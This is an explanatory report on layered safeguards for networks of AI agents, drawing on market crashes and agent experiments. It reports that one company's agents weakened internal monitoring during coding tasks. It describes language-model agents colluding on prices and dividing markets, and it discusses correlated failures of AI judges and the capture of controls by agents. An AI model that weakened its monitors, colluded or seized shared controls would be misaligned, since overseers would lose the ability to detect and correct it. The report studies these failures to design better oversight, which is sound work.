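The agents would keep outbidding one another until 9:30, when the price reached $5.71. The next order would cost about $62,800, so the spending limit would stop the bidding. By then, the hospital groups would have paid about $188,000 more than usual and bought 110,000 of the 120,000 bags.

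The later layers would then work from poor information. Each hospital group's log would show only orders within its limits, so no group would have an obvious incident to report. The authority might first hear of the problem on Wednesday, from a small clinic that could find little saline, and only at nearly three times the usual price. The authority could easily conclude that demand had exceeded supply and require hospitals to keep more saline in stock. The agents would then place even larger orders the next time the price rose.

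Removing the agents' spending limits instead would cause a different failure. At 9:04, the mistaken order for 100,000 bags would use up the distributors' remaining stock. The price would be only $2.66, too low to trip the circuit breaker.

Without regulation, the circuit breaker would still stop the spiral on Monday. But nobody would have to compare the six agents' rules, so the spiral could happen again the following week, perhaps on a marketplace with no circuit breaker.

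### What each layer hands to the others

| From | To | What it hands over | In the saline incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Monitoring | A duty to keep logs | The operator records every offer to the second |
| Monitoring | Incident reports | Evidence | The order and timing of the offers |
| Incident reports | Audits | A question to investigate | Why did the price rise without a shortage? |
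| Audits | Monitors and licence conditions | Faults to correct | Alerts slow the bidding, and agents check stock levels |

These exchanges make the layers useful to one another, but they can also spread errors. If the operator's log recorded only the hour of each offer, the spiral would look like a coincidence in which four hospital groups needed saline on the same morning. The report would repeat that mistake, the auditor might investigate the wrong question, and the licence condition might address the wrong problem.

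### Do four layers multiply protection?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains the usual argument for layers. If safeguards fail independently, the chance that all of them miss a problem is the product of their individual chances of missing it. Four such layers that each miss 10% of failures would together miss 1 in 10,000.

Layers provide much less protection if they tend to fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

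Engineers have a simple way to estimate cases between these extremes. The beta-factor model dates from 1974, when the nuclear industry needed to calculate how often one event would disable several backup systems. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, describe how it divides a component's failures into those with a shared cause and those that happen independently. Applied to layers of safeguards, it gives:

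P ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

Here P is the chance that every layer misses a failure, q is the chance that any one layer misses it, n is the number of layers, and β is the fraction of each layer's misses that come from a shared cause. The model assumes that a shared cause defeats every layer, so βq appears only once, however many layers there are. The part in square brackets covers independent misses, whose probabilities still multiply across layers.

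With four layers, a 10% miss rate and a tenth of misses from a shared cause, the chance is:

0.1 × 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1)⁴ ≈ 0.0101

That is roughly 1 in 100, about a hundred times the estimate for independent layers. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real network of agents.

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. A fifth layer of the same kind would lower the chance that every layer fails only from 1.007% to 1.001%, whereas halving β would cut it to about 0.5%. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on safety at the Large Hadron Collider particle accelerator, similarly notes that even a fairly small common cause can account for most of the chance that two safeguards both fail.

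The basic model is probably too pessimistic for four layers. Govardhan Rao and colleagues report that it works well for two redundant components but predicts more failures than engineers observe in systems with more backups. One reason could be that a shared cause often leaves some components working. Suppose the chance of a shared cause stays at 1%, but half of these causes leave one layer intact. The chance that everything fails then falls to about 1 in 180, which is still far above 1 in 10,000.

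Choosing β is also difficult. Engineers estimate it from records of past failures or by asking experts to score a system's defences. Govardhan Rao and colleagues found 20 versions of the model, all of which need some expert judgement. Networks of agents have no comparable record of failures, so the formula is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often a design will fail.

### Four AI judges that miss the same actions

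Measurements exist for one small part of a layered system, the AI judges that some companies use. These are language models that decide whether to allow an action an agent proposes. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested four of them on 560 actions that a safeguard should block.

The four judges each failed to stop 13% of the actions on average, counting a request for human review as a miss. If their errors had been independent, all four would have missed the same action about once in 3,600 cases. They all missed it in 19 of 560 cases, or about once in 29.

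If requests for review count as catches instead, two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, together they would have missed 1.1%, but they missed 5.2%. In the beta-factor formula, this corresponds to a β of nearly 0.5, so the value of 0.1 in the earlier example may be too low for layers that all rely on AI models.

Yang couldn't determine how much of the overlap came from similarities between the judges. Some actions may be hard for any judge to recognise as dangerous. Either way, an operator gets much less protection from adding a second judge than they would expect from that judge's own test score.

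Adding a different kind of check helped far more. Yang also tested 174 fixed rules that search the text of an action for dangerous patterns. On their own, the rules missed 13.9% of the actions, slightly more than the average judge. But when Yang combined them with the four judges, the number of actions that every check missed fell from 19 to 2.

The study did not test attackers who adapted to the safeguards, and its sample was too small to establish that the rules and judges fail independently. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that a safeguard's score when tested alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to the others.

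### What the layers have in common

An AI model used in several layers is the most obvious shared cause of failure. If the purchasing agents, the monitor and the auditor's software all use one model, a flaw in that model can both cause a failure and hide it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes this risk in software development, where similar models may write a program, defend it and test it. A flaw that none of them detects gets into the program, past the defences and through the tests. The paper cites an experiment in which AI agents, using 23 models between them, wrote 48 programs to the same specification. The programs had many failures in common.

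A monitor is also vulnerable if the agents it watches can change it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring during coding tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

Shared records are a less visible cause of joint failure. The monitor, the incident report, the audit and the licence decision may all rely on the same operator's log. An error or omission in that log can then undermine all four, even though the authority may think they are separate safeguards. Even a hash chain wouldn't reveal an offer that the operator never recorded.

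Budget cuts by the operator can also weaken several layers at once. Dung and Mai list unwillingness to pay for safety among the general ways alignment techniques can fail. The same applies to an operator, which might respond to a bad year by cutting reviewers, postponing shutdown drills and hiring a cheaper auditor.

### When someone captures the controls

The owner of central infrastructure can also undermine its safeguards deliberately. Suppose a large saline distributor bought the marketplace. It could raise the circuit breaker's threshold from 50% to 500%, so that price spirals continued for longer. It could suspend rival distributors' credentials and leave its own unusual trades out of the log. The agents' spending limits would still work, but a company that profits from high prices would control the circuit breaker, the identity system, the monitoring and the evidence for regulators.

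Tomašev and colleagues warn that anyone who captures the central enforcement in their proposal could disable the safeguards, bypass them or turn them against other participants. They consider capture both by powerful people and by a highly capable group of agents. Reid and colleagues also list the capture of shared infrastructure by agents among the failures that can affect a whole system.

Dividing control makes capture harder. Suppose three independent bodies share control of the circuit breaker, and changing its threshold requires two of them to agree. If each body has a 5% chance of capture, the chance that someone captures at least two is about 0.7%.

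An emergency halt can't wait for a committee, so any one of the three bodies might have the power to pause trading alone. This creates a smaller risk, because there is a 14% chance that someone has captured at least one body, which could then halt the market for no good reason. A short time limit on any halt that a second body hasn't confirmed would reduce the damage.

These calculations also assume that the bodies are independent of one another. One attacker could compromise all three if they use the same cloud provider or depend on the same government for funding.

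### What it costs to keep layers separate

Operators have several ways to reduce the overlap, and each has a price.

The cheapest combination is often AI judges with fixed rules. The rules do badly in situations their writers did not have in mind. In Yang's study, they missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions in a set that mainly covered cloud computing and software infrastructure, which the rules did not target. Someone also has to keep the rules up to date, and an attacker who knows them can avoid them.

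More rules don't necessarily help. Yang added a set of rules for cloud computing, and the rules' own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the AI judges had already caught almost all of the actions that the new rules caught, and the combined system let through the same actions as before.

Another option is to use several AI models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, which favours buying from different companies, but that may not be enough. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested AI judges that choose the better of two answers. On its main test, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from one company did.

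By Hossain and colleagues' measure, six leading models provided as much independent evidence as 1.9 unrelated judges, and adding five smaller models raised this to 3.8. The larger group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly more often than the six leading models' 90%. But a group of three leading models from different companies reached 93.3%, so the most varied group was not the most accurate.

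Layers can also use different evidence. A failure of a particle detector's cooling system may show up in the coolant's flow, pressure or temperature, so one broken sensor need not hide it. For saline, one monitor could track prices and another the number of bags hospitals give to patients. If prices doubled while use stayed the same, a shortage would be an unlikely explanation. Hospitals would have to share their usage data, which they might consider confidential.

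Auditors and regulators can rely less on the operator's log by checking it against records they collect directly from buyers and sellers, though this takes longer.

Separation can also slow a response. A monitor that runs outside the marketplace is harder for the operator to tamper with, but it receives data later and may not have the power to stop a trade. It therefore makes sense to keep the fast safeguards close to the market and the slower checks on those safeguards outside it.

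Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often favour techniques that fail differently from existing ones over techniques that fail less often but in the same way. By the same reasoning, an operator that already has one good AI judge will usually gain more from spending on a different type of check than on a second judge.

### Can more layers make people careless?

People may take less care when they expect another safeguard to catch their mistakes. Knowing that the marketplace has a circuit breaker, the hospital groups might raise their agents' spending limit from $60,000 to $100,000 to save managers time. If the circuit breaker then failed, the order at 9:33 would buy the last 10,000 bags of saline.

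Whether an extra layer does more harm than good depends largely on how well it works. Suppose a human reviewer misses 10% of dangerous actions, and the operator adds an automated check that independently misses half. If the reviewer stays just as careful, 5% of dangerous actions get past both. If the reviewer relaxes and misses 30%, 15% get past both, which is worse than the 10% that got past the reviewer alone.

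A better check reduces this problem. If it misses only 10%, the result would be no worse than before even if the reviewer approved everything. So a weak safeguard that looks impressive is more dangerous than a strong one, because people may rely on it too much.

Yang's results show how easily testers can overlook this. One AI judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer. If every request for review counts as a catch, the judge's miss rate was 1.4%. If nobody reads the requests, the miss rate rises to 9.8%. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so the study can't show which figure is closer to real use.

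Operators can look for complacency by testing the layers together and then switching off one at a time in a copy of the market. If removing the human reviewer changes nothing, the reviewer is probably approving cases without checking them. These tests are expensive because each one needs realistic cases and staff who don't know which cases are planted.

They should also investigate when a later layer catches a problem that an earlier one should have stopped. In the saline incident, the circuit breaker worked only after four agents had acted on a bad rule and the alert had reached a person too late. Because the breaker did work and the extra cost was small, the operator could easily have called the morning a success without investigating those earlier failures.

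## What evidence is there that rules and monitoring together reduce harm?

Nobody has tested the full layered framework on deployed AI agents. The closest evidence comes from financial markets, where trading programs have dealt with one another for decades under both technical controls and regulation, and from experiments that place language-model agents in small simulated economies, with and without enforced rules.

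### The Flash Crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the main US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. This account comes from staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulators of share and futures markets.

The fall began at 2:32 p.m., when a fund manager's program, working as designed, started selling 75,000 contracts in a future that tracks the S&P 500 share index. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. That rule works if heavy trading means many buyers, but Mother Jones (2010) quotes the regulators' finding that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds,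 were rapidly passing the same contracts back and forth.

Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, and the program sells 9% of that number, or 900, in the next. If the fast programs then resell the same contracts to one another until volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, although no new buyer has arrived.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund manager's program starts selling |
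| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them |
| 2:45:27 | The future has fallen more than 5% since 2:41 |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's circuit breaker pauses trading for five seconds, and the price then starts to recover |
| About 3:00 | Most share prices are back near their earlier levels |

The regulators treated the five-second pause as evidence that a halt gives traders time to reassess and to reset their programs. But this was only one event, and buyers might have returned without the pause. The pause covered only the futures market, and many individual shares kept falling after it ended because firms that normally offer to buy and sell all day had withdrawn.

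The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, that took place at prices more than 60% away from earlier values. Less extreme trades stood, so an investor whose standing order sold a $40 share for $15 got the share back, but one whose order sold at $20 did not.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its software. SEC (2013) traced the loss to an order router that still contained an unused function, which a code change in 2005 had broken. When Knight installed new code incorrectly in late July, some orders triggered the old function. The router no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders to fill 212.

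By the time it stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own, according to the SEC order that Courthouse News quotes.

A rule against this kind of accident was already in force. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. It requires brokers to run automatic checks before an order reaches the market and to reject orders that would take the firm past a preset financial limit or that look like errors or duplicates. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

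A working position limit could have prevented nearly all the loss. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $148 million a minute on average, so a $100 million limit would have stopped the router in under a minute. If losses grew in proportion to positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million.

Knight had financial controls, but it hadn't linked them to the account that received the faulty trades. When it reviewed its safeguards, it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. An internal system also generated 97 emails about the error, starting before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day. During the incident, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working correctly.

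The case shows that a rule isn't enough unless someone checks that firms have built the safeguards it requires. It is weak evidence against pre-trade checks themselves, because Knight lacked the necessary ones. The SEC's $12 million penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost in the accident, so it added little to the firm's reasons to be careful. The published list of missing controls was probably more useful to other brokers.

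### Did the new controls work?

The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, which have applied since January 2018, are more specific about testing and shutdown. A firm must test its algorithms away from the live market before using them, monitor them in real time, and review its systems every year. It must also have a "kill" function that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU, and such controls worked in part during an accident in London in May 2022. A Citigroup trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Automatic checks blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm that split it into smaller orders and sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest. Regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million, partly because the trader could dismiss a long list of warnings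 without reading them all. Each safeguard reduced the damage, but a check that rejected the whole order would have prevented it.

Trading halts have a longer record. Soon after the Flash Crash, the SEC worked with the exchanges on pauses for individual shares. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses*, trading in a share stopped for five minutes if its price moved at least 10% within five minutes. The SEC also banned stub quotes, which firms posted at prices far from the market only because they had to quote something, and which accounted for a significant proportion of the extreme trades on the day of the crash. The pauses did not operate before 9:45 a.m., so they were off for the first 15 of Knight's 45 minutes.

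In 2013, the exchanges replaced these pauses with moving price bands. A share can't trade outside its band, and trading pauses if the price stays stuck at the edge. On August 24, 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese markets, this system produced 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. The halts widened the gaps between the prices of exchange-traded funds and the value of the shares they held. Traders normally keep the two close by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, but they can't do this safely when trading in the fund or its shares keeps stopping. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by about a quarter, while the index was down only about 5%.

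The same problem could occur in a network of agents. If an operator paused the timber yard's agent but not the payment company's, the furniture maker might pay for timber that nobody would dispatch. Operators therefore need to pause agents that depend on one another together, or at least tell the others when one has stopped.

The halts of March 2020 went more smoothly. On four days that month, the S&P 500 fell 7% and triggered a 15-minute pause in the whole US share market. On March 16 the index still closed down 12%, but it never reached the 13% that would have triggered a second pause. The closing price alone would be an unfair test of the halts, because investors had good reason to sell and a halt is meant to keep trading orderly rather than hold prices up. A working group of exchanges and other market firms later judged that the halts had worked as intended and recommended keeping the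 thresholds, but its members had helped to run the system they were judging.

China's new circuit breaker had much worse results in January 2016. It paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Because the thresholds were so close together, investors had reason to sell quickly after the first halt, before the second closed the market. On January 7, the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the system that night, after four days of use. A circuit breaker can therefore speed up the selling it is meant to stop if its thresholds are too close together.

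None of these episodes has a control group. The evidence that the halts in March 2020 reduced harm, for example, rests on judgement about what would have happened without them.

### The cost of one shared record

Regulators took almost five months to publish their full account of the Flash Crash. In 2012, the SEC told the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database that tracks every order in US shares and options from start to finish across all brokers and exchanges.

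Under the plan the SEC approved in 2016, large brokers were due to start reporting in November 2018. They started in June 2020, after the exchanges replaced the first contractor, and the part of the system that identifies customers was not finished until 2024. The SEC had estimated in 2016 that compliance would cost the industry about $2.4 billion at first and $1.7 billion a year afterwards. The exchanges and brokers then fought over who should pay for the database, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court overturned the SEC's order on how to share the cost. InvestmentNews reports that the SEC has since proposed an overhaul.

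The audit trail helps investigators, but it can't stop a crash, because firms have until the next morning to report. Brokers and exchanges still have to catch problems as they happen. Agent networks would probably need the same division of work. The audit trail also took twelve years, even though the SEC had legal power over every firm involved, so a similar record for agent networks could well take a long time.

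### Where the comparison with finance fails

Trading programs are a useful precedent because they interact quickly and can together cause harm even when each follows its instructions. But financial regulators have advantages that nobody has in an open network of agents.

| | US share market | Open network of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Where deals happen | On exchanges and other regulated venues | On any website, or through any message or shared file |
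| Who can take part | Registered brokers, and customers who trade through them | Anyone who can run an agent |
| Form of a deal | A few fixed fields, such as share, price and quantity | Free text, files and requests in many formats |
| Sign of trouble | A price that everyone can see | Often nothing that any one firm can see |
| Reversing a mistake | Exchanges can cancel trades | A leaked file can't be recalled |

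The fixed format lets a program compare an order's size with a limit almost instantly, whereas the payment company's agent would have to interpret the word "authorised". Central exchanges also matter, because a pre-trade check works only if every order passes through it. An agent blocked by one service may try another website.

Financial evidence is therefore most relevant to a marketplace with an operator, like the one in the DeepMind proposal. That operator could check orders, require a common format and halt trading. For agents that meet on the open web, the evidence is more useful for identifying what is missing than for showing what would work.

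Agents may be easier to govern than trading programs in one respect, because many of them take seconds or minutes over a step that a trading program completes in a fraction of a second. This gives monitors more time to act, but the AI Village's search for a contact list that didn't exist showed that extra time isn't enough by itself.

### A written ban against enforced sanctions

Pierucci and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on combining rules with monitoring. They tested their *Institutional AI* proposal in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, could both make the same two products. They couldn't talk to each other, but they could collude by each concentrating on a different product.

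The researchers compared three regimes. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, each agent's instructions included a written ban on collusion and dividing the market. In the third, software checked the firms' output against fixed thresholds and imposed penalties. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. It could earn credits towards smaller fines by competing again, and it received a notice of its status every round.

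Each run received a collusion score from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms had divided the market compared with ordinary competition.

| Regime | Average score | Runs with strong or severe collusion | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and sanctions | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

Each regime was tested in 90 runs, divided equally among six pairings of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Sanctions lowered the average score by 1.28 points compared with no rules, a large effect (about 1.3 standard deviations), and the score fell in all six pairings. The written ban had little effect overall and may have backfired with two copies of GPT-5 Mini, whose average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Pairing different companies' models didn't reliably prevent collusion.

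The proposal includes a simple formula for when penalties should deter a firm that cares only about profit:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the chance that monitoring leads to a penalty, S is the size of the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns an extra $1,000 and monitoring leads to a penalty half the time, the penalty must be at least $2,000. If monitoring leads to a penalty 90% of the time, about $1,111 is enough. Monitoring and penalties can partly replace each other, but neither works if the other is zero.

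The sanctions corrected misconduct more than they deterred it. The software intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. A real authority that had to intervene so often would need a quick appeals process, which the simulation left out.

The experiment's main weakness is that the software penalised some of the same patterns that determined the final score. Firms could in theory have restricted their total output while splitting each product evenly. Customers would then have paid monopoly prices, but the score would have been zero. The firms' total profit fell by 16%, which suggests more competition, but fines may account for part of the fall. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that sanctions reduced market division, and weaker evidence that customers benefited.

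Monitoring was also unusually easy because the monitor saw both firms' output immediately, and neither firm could leave the market or hide a sale. The researchers did not test monitoring without penalties, so they could not separate the effect of the fines from that of the regular notices.

### Warnings, penalties and a third seller

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested a warning and a penalty separately. Two agents built on the model DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds. Garra scored prices in the last 50 rounds on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price a monopolist would charge.

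With no regulator, the average score was 0.57. A warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced it to 0.24, and penalties reduced it to 0.08. The penalties grew with the amount and duration of overcharging. Garra did not tell the agents about the penalties, and a keyword search of the agents' written plans found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. The agents saw only their lower profits, so penalties may influence an agent's prices even if the agent doesn't know the rule.

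Those figures are for agents instructed not to undermine profitability. Other agents were encouraged in their instructions to try aggressive prices and told that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. They scored −0.17 with no regulator, lower than the first group scored with penalties. An auditor of pricing agents should therefore check the agents' instructions as well as their prices.

Adding a third seller that chose random prices around the old competitive level had the largest effect. The two agents' prices fell below the new benchmark for three sellers. But in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, adding a third patient agent raised prices, so a third seller doesn't always help. The random seller may have helped because the others could not settle into a pattern with it.

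Garra used one model and ran each combination of instructions and regulation only seven times, so the exact figures are uncertain. The regulator also knew the competitive price, which a real authority would have to estimate from costs that firms may not want to reveal.

Both experiments judged firms by their output or prices, not by their stated reasons. This avoids the problem Lee and Park found, where a model's reasoning matches its behaviour but its prices stay high.

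### Can agents govern themselves?

If agents could make and follow their own rules, they would need less outside regulation. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cooperate or Collapse* with a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The remaining fish double every month, so the agents can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely. If they leave less than 5 tons, the fishery collapses. The agents can discuss their catches, but no authority can limit or punish them.

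Most of the 15 models tested never kept a resource going for the full 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53.3% of runs. When a newcomer joined with instructions to care only about its own profit, the rate dropped to 33.3%. Agents overused the resource 21% less when they could communicate.

Newer models do better in some versions of the game. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports that four agents with equal power preserved a shared fund in every run with GPT-5 and with four of the other five models in the main results. But the game's rules explain some of the improvement. GPT-4o, which scored 53.3% in GovSim, succeeded in every run of this game, where each agent also earned a share of whatever remained in the fund.

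Borah then let one agent choose last, after seeing what the others had taken. When this agent had the same limit as everyone else, GPT-5 still preserved the fund in all five runs. Without that limit, the fund collapsed in all five, after about four rounds on average. The smaller GPT-4o-mini failed to preserve the fund even with the limit.

In another version, the powerful agent also announced how much money was left, and the others couldn't check. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 100% to 60%. The drop illustrates the danger of relying on records that the most powerful participant controls, though its size is uncertain because each version was run only five times.

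In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents a stronger form of self-government. The agents wrote laws as short computer programs, tested them and voted on them, and the simulation enforced any law that passed. Rehm used eight newer models and counted a run as a success if the fishery lasted 12 rounds and no agent starved.

When the lake had enough fish to feed all five agents, the success rate was 52.5% without laws and 75% with laws the agents made themselves. With 40 runs in each group, that difference could be due to chance after Rehm corrected for testing several outcomes. When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, the success rate was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

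The agents often proposed laws that would have left fewer agents to feed, but they rarely passed them. In a separate test, Rehm showed voters two versions of the same law. 8% voted for it when a preview named the agent it would remove, compared with 55% when the removal would come later and the preview named nobody. Most voters understood the delayed version, since two-thirds mentioned the removal in their reasons.

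This result gives some support for outside authority, because agents may vote down a rule that the group needs. But letting one agent pass laws alone raised the success rate only to 15%, an increase that wasn't statistically significant. A shared reserve of 100 units raised it to 27.5%, mostly without removing anyone. Like the cash requirement for the payment company, a reserve can prevent a crisis that better rules might not solve once it starts.

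### Reputation and contracts

A public register or incident record could reduce harm by showing agents which partners to avoid. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of reputation with other ways to encourage cooperation. Six models played four games in which each player does better by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. The researchers measured how much of the benefit from full cooperation the players achieved.

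| Arrangement | Share of the benefit achieved |
|---|---|
| One game, with no help | 7% |
| New partners, with their full history shown | 23% |
| New partners, with only their own recent actions shown | 32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A neutral mediator who can act for the players | 70% |
| Contracts with automatic payments | 80% |

In theory, all of these arrangements except the single game can sustain cooperation among rational players. In practice, reputation was the weakest, and giving agents more history didn't help. The models were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record.

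Registers still help people find whoever is responsible for an agent. But the experiment suggests that publishing a firm's record won't change much if acting on it is left to other firms' agents. A marketplace would do better to base a rule on the record, such as requiring a larger deposit from firms with unresolved incidents.

Contracts did best in the game, but payments there were automatic and undisputed. Real firms would sometimes need a court to settle payment disputes. The sawmill that lost its money also had no contract covering what the three agents did together.

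Leaving agents to punish one another could do harm. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) studied a game in which agents could pay to punish others. The paper points out that punishing is itself a sacrifice for the common good, so selfish agents will leave it to someone else. In a similar game, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that small models directed more punishment at the agents that contributed most. Those models had at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the finding may not apply to the best current models, but it is still a reason to give a body with defined rules the power to punish.

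### What would a real trial look like?

The experiments had control groups, but the researchers chose the offence, built the detector and gave it perfect data. The financial record involves real money and real mistakes, but it has no control group to show what would have happened under different rules. Both support the narrower claim that automatic limits and penalties restrain software better than written instructions do, provided that someone measures the right thing and the controls are connected to the software. None of the experiments included licences, incident reports, independent audits or insurance, so they can't show how much those measures add.

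A marketplace could test some of these safeguards on real agents by introducing them in stages. Trading pauses for individual shares began with companies in the S&P 500 and later covered the larger Russell 1000. A marketplace operator could instead choose at random which product categories get a new safeguard first, then compare them with the rest.

Rare harms would make even this trial slow. Suppose a marketplace has 200 product categories, a harmful price spiral occurs in 2% of them each month, and the safeguard prevents half of the spirals. If half of the categories had the safeguard, about 24 spirals would occur over a year in the unprotected categories and 12 in the protected ones. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in 15, even if the safeguard did nothing. Counting near misses as well would give an earlier answer, but only if the safeguard reduces them for the same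 reasons it reduces the harm.

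## Which laws and authorities can already act, including across borders?

The European Union, Britain, Singapore and the United States have no law written for networks of AI agents. Each has laws or guidance that apply to some of the firms involved, but these differ in whom they bind, what firms must monitor, who can demand data and who can stop an agent. In the United States, the most relevant bodies are NIST, which writes standards, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that supervises brokers.

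| Regime | Whom it binds | What they must monitor | Who can demand data | Who can stop an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model duties | Developers of general-purpose models | Large-scale risks from the most capable models | The EU's AI Office | The European Commission can make the developer restrict or withdraw the model |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties (from December 2027) | Developers and deployers of systems for sensitive uses | How the system behaves in use | National authorities | The deployer must suspend a system that poses a risk, and authorities can order its withdrawal |
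| UK's existing laws | Firms that handle personal data, serve consumers, offer financial services or run online platforms | Depends on the law | Each regulator in its own field | Each regulator can act against conduct that breaks its rules |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Nobody | Nothing, though it recommends continuous monitoring | Nobody | The deployer |
| NIST's standards for agents | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | Nobody |
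| FINRA's rules | Brokers | Their whole business, including what agents do | FINRA | The broker, and FINRA can suspend or expel the broker |

### How the EU's AI Act reaches agents

The AI Act does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that this was deliberate, because the Act regulates AI systems by what they do rather than how engineers build them. An agent fits the Act's definition of an AI system, and it can trigger one set of duties for the model inside it and another for the whole system.

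The duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. These developers must document their models and give the companies that build on them the information they need. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

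The voluntary Code of Practice for these developers mentions safeguards for groups of agents, such as ways to identify agents and protocols for communication between them. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the code doesn't require any of these safeguards. Each developer decides which are suitable.

Whether the stricter duties for whole systems apply depends on how the system is used. In Nannini and colleagues' classification of nine agent types, an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that answers customers and issues refunds normally isn't, unless its work is used in decisions about credit or insurance. These duties, like incident reporting for high-risk systems, now start in December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and in August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. EU governments gave the delay final approval in June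 2026, largely because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late.

Firms classify their own systems, and most don't need an authority's approval before launch. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts examined 106 uses of AI and couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. For example, it is unclear whether an agent that trains a company's staff counts as part of a "vocational training institution".

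Which authority supervises an agent also depends on who built the agent and its underlying model. If one company made both, the AI Office supervises both. If a German firm builds a recruitment agent on an American company's model, a German authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. On paper, national authorities can demand documents and datasets, inspect premises without warning and, under certain conditions, read source code. They can also ask internet companies to block access to a dangerous system.

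None of this covers the timber purchase well, because neither ordering timber nor paying for it is a high-risk use. The Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but this duty does not apply when the timber yard's agent deals with another agent. Companies that supply the tools agents use, such as a shared order form, may fall outside the Act's main categories.

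### What happens after launch

Even for high-risk agents, Gardhouse and colleagues find a gap between designing for human oversight and practising it. The developer must build a system that people can understand, override and stop. The deployer must assign trained people to oversee it, follow the developer's instructions and suspend the system if a risk appears. But the Act doesn't clearly require the deployer to set up every safeguard the developer describes. For example, a recruitment company that buys an agent with a screen for approving each rejection might comply without using the screen.

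The required stop button is also less useful for agents than for most machines. Someone has to know when to press it, and the system needs a safe state to stop in. Stopping the payment company's agent a second after it paid the timber yard would not bring the money back.

Developers of high-risk systems must keep collecting performance data after launch, and authorities can ask for it. But the Act relies largely on reports written before a product goes on sale, which is one reason Gardhouse and colleagues find its oversight too intermittent for agents.

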